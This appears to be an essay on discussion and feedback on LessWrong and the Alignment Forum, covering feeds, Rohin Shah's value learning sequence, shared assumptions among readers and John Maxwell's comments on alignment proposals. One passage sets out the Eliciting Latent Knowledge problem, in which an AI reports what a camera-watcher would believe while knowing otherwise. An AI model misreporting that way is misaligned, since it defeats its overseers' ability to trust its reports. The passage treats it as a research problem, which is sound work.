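### Slower discussions

Maxwell wanted slower discussions partly to help people focus. He also thought that returning to a subject over several days would help them remember it and have new ideas. He recalled hearing of research in which brainstorming for five minutes a day over five days produced more varied ideas than a single 25-minute session.

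One user suggested personalising the homepage's Recent Discussion section to favour comments on posts the reader had read or upvoted, and replies to comments they had upvoted. The user expected to comment more if people were likely to see replies to old posts.

LessWrong moved in this direction several years later. In *Your Subscribed Feed*, Ruby (2024) announced a page of posts and comments from users the reader followed. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* describes a front page where half the posts are personal recommendations, because LessWrong is meant to be "timeless and not news-driven". The closest match to the 2019 suggestion was a personalised stream of posts and comments, which Ruby (2025) introduced in *LessWrong Feed* on 28 May 2025. The stream later replaced Recent Discussion.

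Ruby wanted to let people sample a post before opening it, find kinds of content they were missing, and follow conversations they had joined. He had subscribed to comments by a few users, and his notifications overflowed. He also worried that feeds train people to prefer short, quickly rewarding material, and proposed judging this feed partly by "unregretted user minutes", the time users are later glad they spent.

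Some users were unhappy, including one who already spent more time on LessWrong than they thought wise. Another had liked Recent Discussion because its comments were fresh and replies were likely to be answered. The feed left them unsure which discussions were worth joining. If Maxwell was right that people comment when they expect replies, this is a serious drawback, because a personalised feed shows each reader something different instead of pointing everyone to the same conversations, as a shared list does.

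### Quick posts and careful ones

The 2017 list came up again in November 2025 at Inkhaven, a writing event where participants published a blog post every day for a month. In *Why people like your quick bullshit takes better than your high-effort posts*, eukaryote, one of the coaches, describes writers whose hurried posts reached the front page of Hacker News while the research they cared about went mostly unread. eukaryote argues that quick posts do better because they tend to be short, casual and a little controversial, on subjects that interest many people and need no background. A commenter summarized *Writing That Provokes Comments* as "step 1: be wrong" and linked to it.

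Not everyone on LessWrong had the same experience. One commenter said their most carefully researched posts were nearly always their most popular. Another reported that three of their posts that took a lot of effort had scored 2, 44 and 57 karma, while a quick one had scored 163. But three other laborious posts, which they had aimed specifically at LessWrong's readers, had scored 241, 295 and 336. Karma isn't the same as comments, but these scores suggest that effort matters less than writing for the site's readers.

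eukaryote advised writers not to treat the numbers as a measure of a post's value. In 2017, eukaryote had summarised an 83-page report on biosecurity, and very few people seemed to care. But a major funder in the field later came up to eukaryote at an event to say how much they had appreciated it, because they had wanted to know what was in the report without reading all 83 pages.

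## Feedback on AI alignment ideas

Maxwell raised AI alignment in the comments, not in the post itself, when he answered Pace's point about introductory texts. He said that one such text, Rohin Shah's sequence of posts on value learning, had just gone by "without much of an audience to read & comment on it". Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, had finished the sequence six days before Maxwell's post. The sequence repeated some ideas from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Maxwell thought a lively discussion could have advanced those ideas, or at least brought out people's objections to them.

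### The value learning sequence

Value learning means having an AI system work out what people want, usually from what they do. Shah's first chapter argues against the ambitious version, in which the system infers everything people value and then maximises it, because the system can't tell goals from mistakes by behaviour alone. For example, someone who loses at chess may have been trying to win and played badly, or may have been trying to lose. The second chapter questions whether an advanced AI must pursue goals, and the third covers narrower uses, such as learning the norms people follow.

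LessWrong's index pages for *Value Learning* and *Goal-Directedness* give comment counts for 18 of the 19 posts, including the preface. Those 18 posts have 310 comments, with a mean of about 17 and a median of 12.5. Both averages are well above those for Maxwell's own week, so Shah got more comments per post than most authors on the site. Christiano wrote only two posts in the sequence, which have 20 and 16 comments. His November 2018 post "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", which was outside the sequence, has 84.

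Readers may have written some of these comments after Maxwell complained. "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" has 69 comments, and the average falls to 14 without it. Even so, it is hard to say that posts averaging 14 comments went unnoticed.

Some of the comments also gave the kind of feedback Maxwell had in mind. Shah had asked readers to try to disprove each post, and Wei Dai tried with the first. He objected that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so no amount of watching them in simulated situations would yield one consistent set. Shah answered that this would make any plan to maximise the true human values fail, even if the system didn't learn them from behaviour. Dai then suggested that the AI first learn how a person wants to live while they work out their values. Shah pointed out that this assumes people aren't mistaken about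 that, and Dai admitted that he was almost certainly mistaken about it himself.

The sequence had readers elsewhere too. In *Ambitious Value Learning*, Garriga Alonso (2019) announced a two-hour discussion of the first chapter at Cambridge University, four days after Maxwell's post. In May, Shah took questions on value learning at the AI Safety Reading Group, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019). Any objections people raised in those sessions would have reached the comment section only if someone posted them there.

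### Comments for unfinished ideas

Maxwell thought an idea matters equally whether it appears in a blog post, a journal article or a comment. The moderators had talked about the value of sharing ideas before being sure of them, and he considered comments a very good format for that. In *The case for a bigger audience*, he suggested a button that would let readers tell a commenter to turn a comment into a post. People could then try out an idea in two paragraphs and write the long version only if somebody wanted it.

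Three months later, a discussion called *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* provided some support for this. (AF is the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research run by the LessWrong team, whose posts also appear on LessWrong.) One writer said their finished results drew few comments and compared this to music forums, where people who post their music get little response and people who ask for help get more.

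But several researchers in the same discussion didn't find comments easy to write. One felt that readers expected comments to be very clear, which took time. Another feared that quick comments would contain errors and reflect badly on them, though a listener would excuse the same errors in a short conversation. Maxwell's button would have helped people who had already posted a rough comment, but these researchers weren't posting rough comments.

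The user who refused to give up abstruse topics for more comments was thinking of alignment, and told the others, "I love you all, but I also love AI safety". The value learning sequence suggests that writers don't always have to choose between the two. "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" asks whether an agent that nobody can exploit must be pursuing goals. That is among the most abstruse topics on LessWrong, yet the post drew more comments than Maxwell's post about the site. The user's worry applies better to the sequence's posts on statistical modelling, which drew very few comments.

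### An audience with one outlook

The May discussion began just after its author had been on a retreat with many alignment researchers and found that the vast majority rarely or never posted or commented on the two forums. The author hadn't asked them why, but guessed at reasons ranging from downvotes to the fear of leaving a public record of being wrong. One reply came from Shah, who said that most of the audience shared a set of assumptions about AI safety that he didn't hold. This had little to do with the general reasons people had given Maxwell for staying silent.

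Shah first called these assumptions the viewpoint of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, but decided that this wasn't quite right and renamed them "viewpoint X". He associated it with a security mindset and a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome. People who held it also wanted a chain of logical steps connecting each idea to a full solution, and cared more about precision than about tolerating errors. Shah found most of this reasonable in moderation, and disagreed mainly with the emphasis on utility functions and precision.

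He classed all of the last 20 or so posts on the Alignment Forum, apart from newsletters and a retrospective, as coming from viewpoint X, and he couldn't really remember any comments from outside it. The classification was his alone, he admitted he hadn't defined the category precisely, and he had an interest in the result.

His claim about his own sequence is easier to check. He said that the third chapter contained the view he actually wanted to get across, and that he had written the first two to show people with viewpoint X why anyone might hold it. Readers had given the third chapter fewer upvotes, along with the two posts in the first chapter on misspecification, which is what happens when a system learns from a wrong model of human behaviour. The contents page, also called *Value Learning*, shows which posts belong to each chapter, so the scores and comments can be averaged:

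| Part of the sequence | Posts counted | Average score | Average comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1, misspecification | 2 | 29 | 5.5 |
| Chapter 1, other posts | 4 | 57 | 21 |
| Chapter 2, goals and utility functions | 4 | 82 | 36 |
| Chapter 3, narrow value learning | 6 | 28 | 8 |

(The table leaves out the preface, the conclusion and one post in the third chapter with no listed count.)

Shah was right about the votes, and comments followed the same pattern. Readers may have tired of a long series by January, though the second chapter did better than the first. Maxwell had a point about a missed opportunity, since the part Shah cared about most got little discussion. But audience size doesn't explain this, because much the same audience had just left more than four times as many comments per post on utility functions.

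Assumptions that readers share seriously complicate Maxwell's case. Suppose a post has a flaw that each reader has a one in ten chance of noticing. If twenty readers think independently, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them notices it. If the flaw lies in an assumption that all twenty share, the chance is close to zero, and adding two hundred more readers who share it won't raise the chance much.

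Some comments may make things worse for the author. Shah thought it fairly likely that a critical comment from someone focused on precision and utility functions wouldn't help him, but he would feel obliged to reply anyway. Another participant said authors answer such comments because bystanders might otherwise assume there was no good answer. A third compared the experience to discussing how a shade of green affects an object with someone who insists green doesn't exist.

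The obvious response is to recruit readers with other views. Shah said this would remove his own disincentive, but he didn't know whether it was a good idea overall. He already found discussion across the divide hard, even though he thought he understood viewpoint X very well. He also knew of machine learning researchers who cared about safety but had chosen not to engage with it. Newcomers also had trouble commenting, because anyone who tried to comment on the Alignment Forum without an account there was told to log in or go to LessWrong, with no link to the same post on LessWrong.

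Votes can reinforce a shared outlook. One researcher mostly stayed away from LessWrong because karma interfered with their motivation and research taste, and they didn't think much of the site's average taste. They preferred people to enter the field by finding their own direction rather than following what was popular there. Maxwell had wanted karma to make alignment research addictive, while this researcher described how it might affect the research itself.

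Some of the best feedback was happening in private. Shah and the researcher TurnTrout began disagreeing in the comments on a post about impact measures, which are ways of penalising an AI for large side effects, and then switched to private messages. Shah estimated that they reached a shared understanding about five times faster than they would have with long comments. He credited mainly the instant replies, and partly not having to justify every statement for onlookers. But hardly anyone else could have learned from the transcript, and Shah wasn't sure he would understand it himself in two months, so he posted a summary.

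One user proposed hiring a secretary to take notes at researchers' conversations. The secretary could also take the blame for anything that later looked foolish. The objection was that anyone able to write good notes would probably have more important work to do.

### Maxwell's own comments

Maxwell later wrote the sort of comment he had wanted to see. The Alignment Forum's collection, *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, includes a long exchange with the researcher John Wentworth about Wentworth's 2020 post "Alignment By Default". Wentworth put the chance that AI would turn out aligned without any special effort at about 10 per cent. He hoped that a system trained only to predict the world would form a simple internal concept of human values, which later training could use. Such a system would start with unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data.

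Wentworth had written that an unsupervised learner generally just optimises for predictive power. Maxwell replied that the people who build such systems want a useful representation of the data instead. A program that sorts data into clusters can reach zero error by giving every data point its own cluster, but then it hasn't found any structure. Maxwell offered several ideas from the research literature, including adding noise to the training data.

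The noise idea is to cover a picture, such as a photograph of a tree, with random specks and train a network to recover the original. Because the specks destroy some of the details, the network has to learn what trees generally look like to fill them in. Wentworth was interested in concepts that summarise whatever about an object still matters from far away, once the small details are lost. He thought it very plausible that this kind of training would push a network fairly directly towards such concepts.

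Wentworth wrote that the comment "definitely wins the award for best comment on the post so far". Maxwell thanked him, saying he didn't consider himself an expert on unsupervised learning and expected there was more to find. He also objected to the post's title, because whether things go well if every safety researcher is hit by a bus is a different question from whether unsupervised learning can produce a safe AI. Wentworth basically agreed, but he still didn't expect improvements of this kind to close most of the gap without progress on theory, particularly on what sort of thing human values are.

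This is the best evidence for Maxwell's claim that an audience can supply ideas the author hadn't thought of, though the praise doesn't show that the noise idea works. It also fits Shah's complaint. Maxwell was useful because he had read papers that Wentworth's argument hadn't drawn on, and he helped Wentworth more than many readers who had read the same things as Wentworth would have.

Maxwell's exchange with Christiano was about "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a 2021 report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The problem is how to get an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief may fool the cameras. If people train the AI to answer questions about the diamond, it may learn to give the answer a person watching the cameras would believe, even when it has worked out the diamond is gone.

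Maxwell proposed in a post to ask the AI what other sensors would show, including some that don't exist. He acknowledged that the AI might answer a question about a nonexistent sensor with static, but thought this failure would at least be obvious. Christiano replied that some process has to produce the training examples for imaginary sensors, and the AI might just learn to predict that process. Asking what an ideal sensor would show therefore has much the same problem as asking what is really going on. Removing the AI's knowledge of certain real sensors would also be hard, because an AI that knows a lot about human civilisation would probably know that people can build microphones.

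In 2019, Maxwell had wanted LessWrong's readers to test Christiano's ideas. Here Christiano instead tested a reader's idea and found specific problems with it in a few paragraphs. Comments worked well for this, but the feedback depended on Christiano's time, which was scarce.

Maxwell also suggested a builder/breaker tournament, in which some people propose ways to make an AI safe and others look for cases where the proposals fail. This would give people a reason to criticise work they might otherwise only upvote. Christiano thanked him and said his own group was planning a narrower contest for proposals on the problem it was working on.

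Maxwell returned to promotion in his EA Forum comments, also collected as *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, where he recommended a contest for ideas on how to measure the safety of machine learning systems. He wondered whether organisers should generally set aside at least 10 to 20 per cent of the prize pool for marketing. He would have spent it on podcasts that machine learning researchers listen to and Reddit forums they read. He gave no evidence for the percentage, but these researchers are a better audience than the one in his 2019 post because they might not share LessWrong's assumptions. He also suggested rewarding people for submitting in public so that their entries would advertise the contest. Public entries would also be open to criticism from other people.

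### Reviewing alignment research in 2025 and 2026

LessWrong has grown since 2019, but a technical series can still get almost no comments. On 28 February 2025, Joar Skalse published at least six posts on the theory of reward learning, which is closely related to the subject of Shah's first chapter. LessWrong lists four comments on the six posts, all on the introduction, while the six posts in Shah's first chapter have 95. Readers had less chance to discuss each of Skalse's posts, because he published them within seven minutes, while Shah spread his over ten days. Even so, Maxwell's theory would predict more comments on the later series.

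The same index lists 29 posts from 2025 and the first four months of 2026. Three of them account for 77 of the 128 comments, including one with 34 that asks whether a central problem in alignment is now solved. Sixteen posts have no comments. Some of these are manifestos that scored a single point, but seven of the 19 posts that scored 10 or more also have none. The index covers only one topic, and comment counts don't measure the quality of the comments.

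In *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026), people planning a new alignment journal also called feedback across the field "extremely uneven". They wrote that online forums such as the Alignment Forum distribute work extremely quickly and that a few papers get deep scrutiny, but that feedback often lacks deep expert review "for anything but the very most popular work". They also noted that experts generally get no reward for the time they spend on informal reviews.

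The team behind the Alignment Forum had hoped to avoid this. It thought that twenty years earlier it might have put its effort into a journal or conference, but that an online forum could offer much faster and more comprehensive peer review. The forum was fast, but readers choose what to review, and they tend to choose what others are already discussing.

*An alignment journal coming soon* announces a journal that would pay reviewers, credit them by name and have them write an abstract summarising the review. It would also automate some of the work. Unlike a comment section, a journal has an editor who can ask a particular expert to read a paper that nobody has upvoted. The organisers of the alignment conference ILIAD have started a smaller publication to bridge the gap between the Alignment Forum and academia, and its first issue contained nine papers.

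Neither publication is well suited to a suggestion like Maxwell's about noise, which he made in a comment on a subject he didn't claim to know well.
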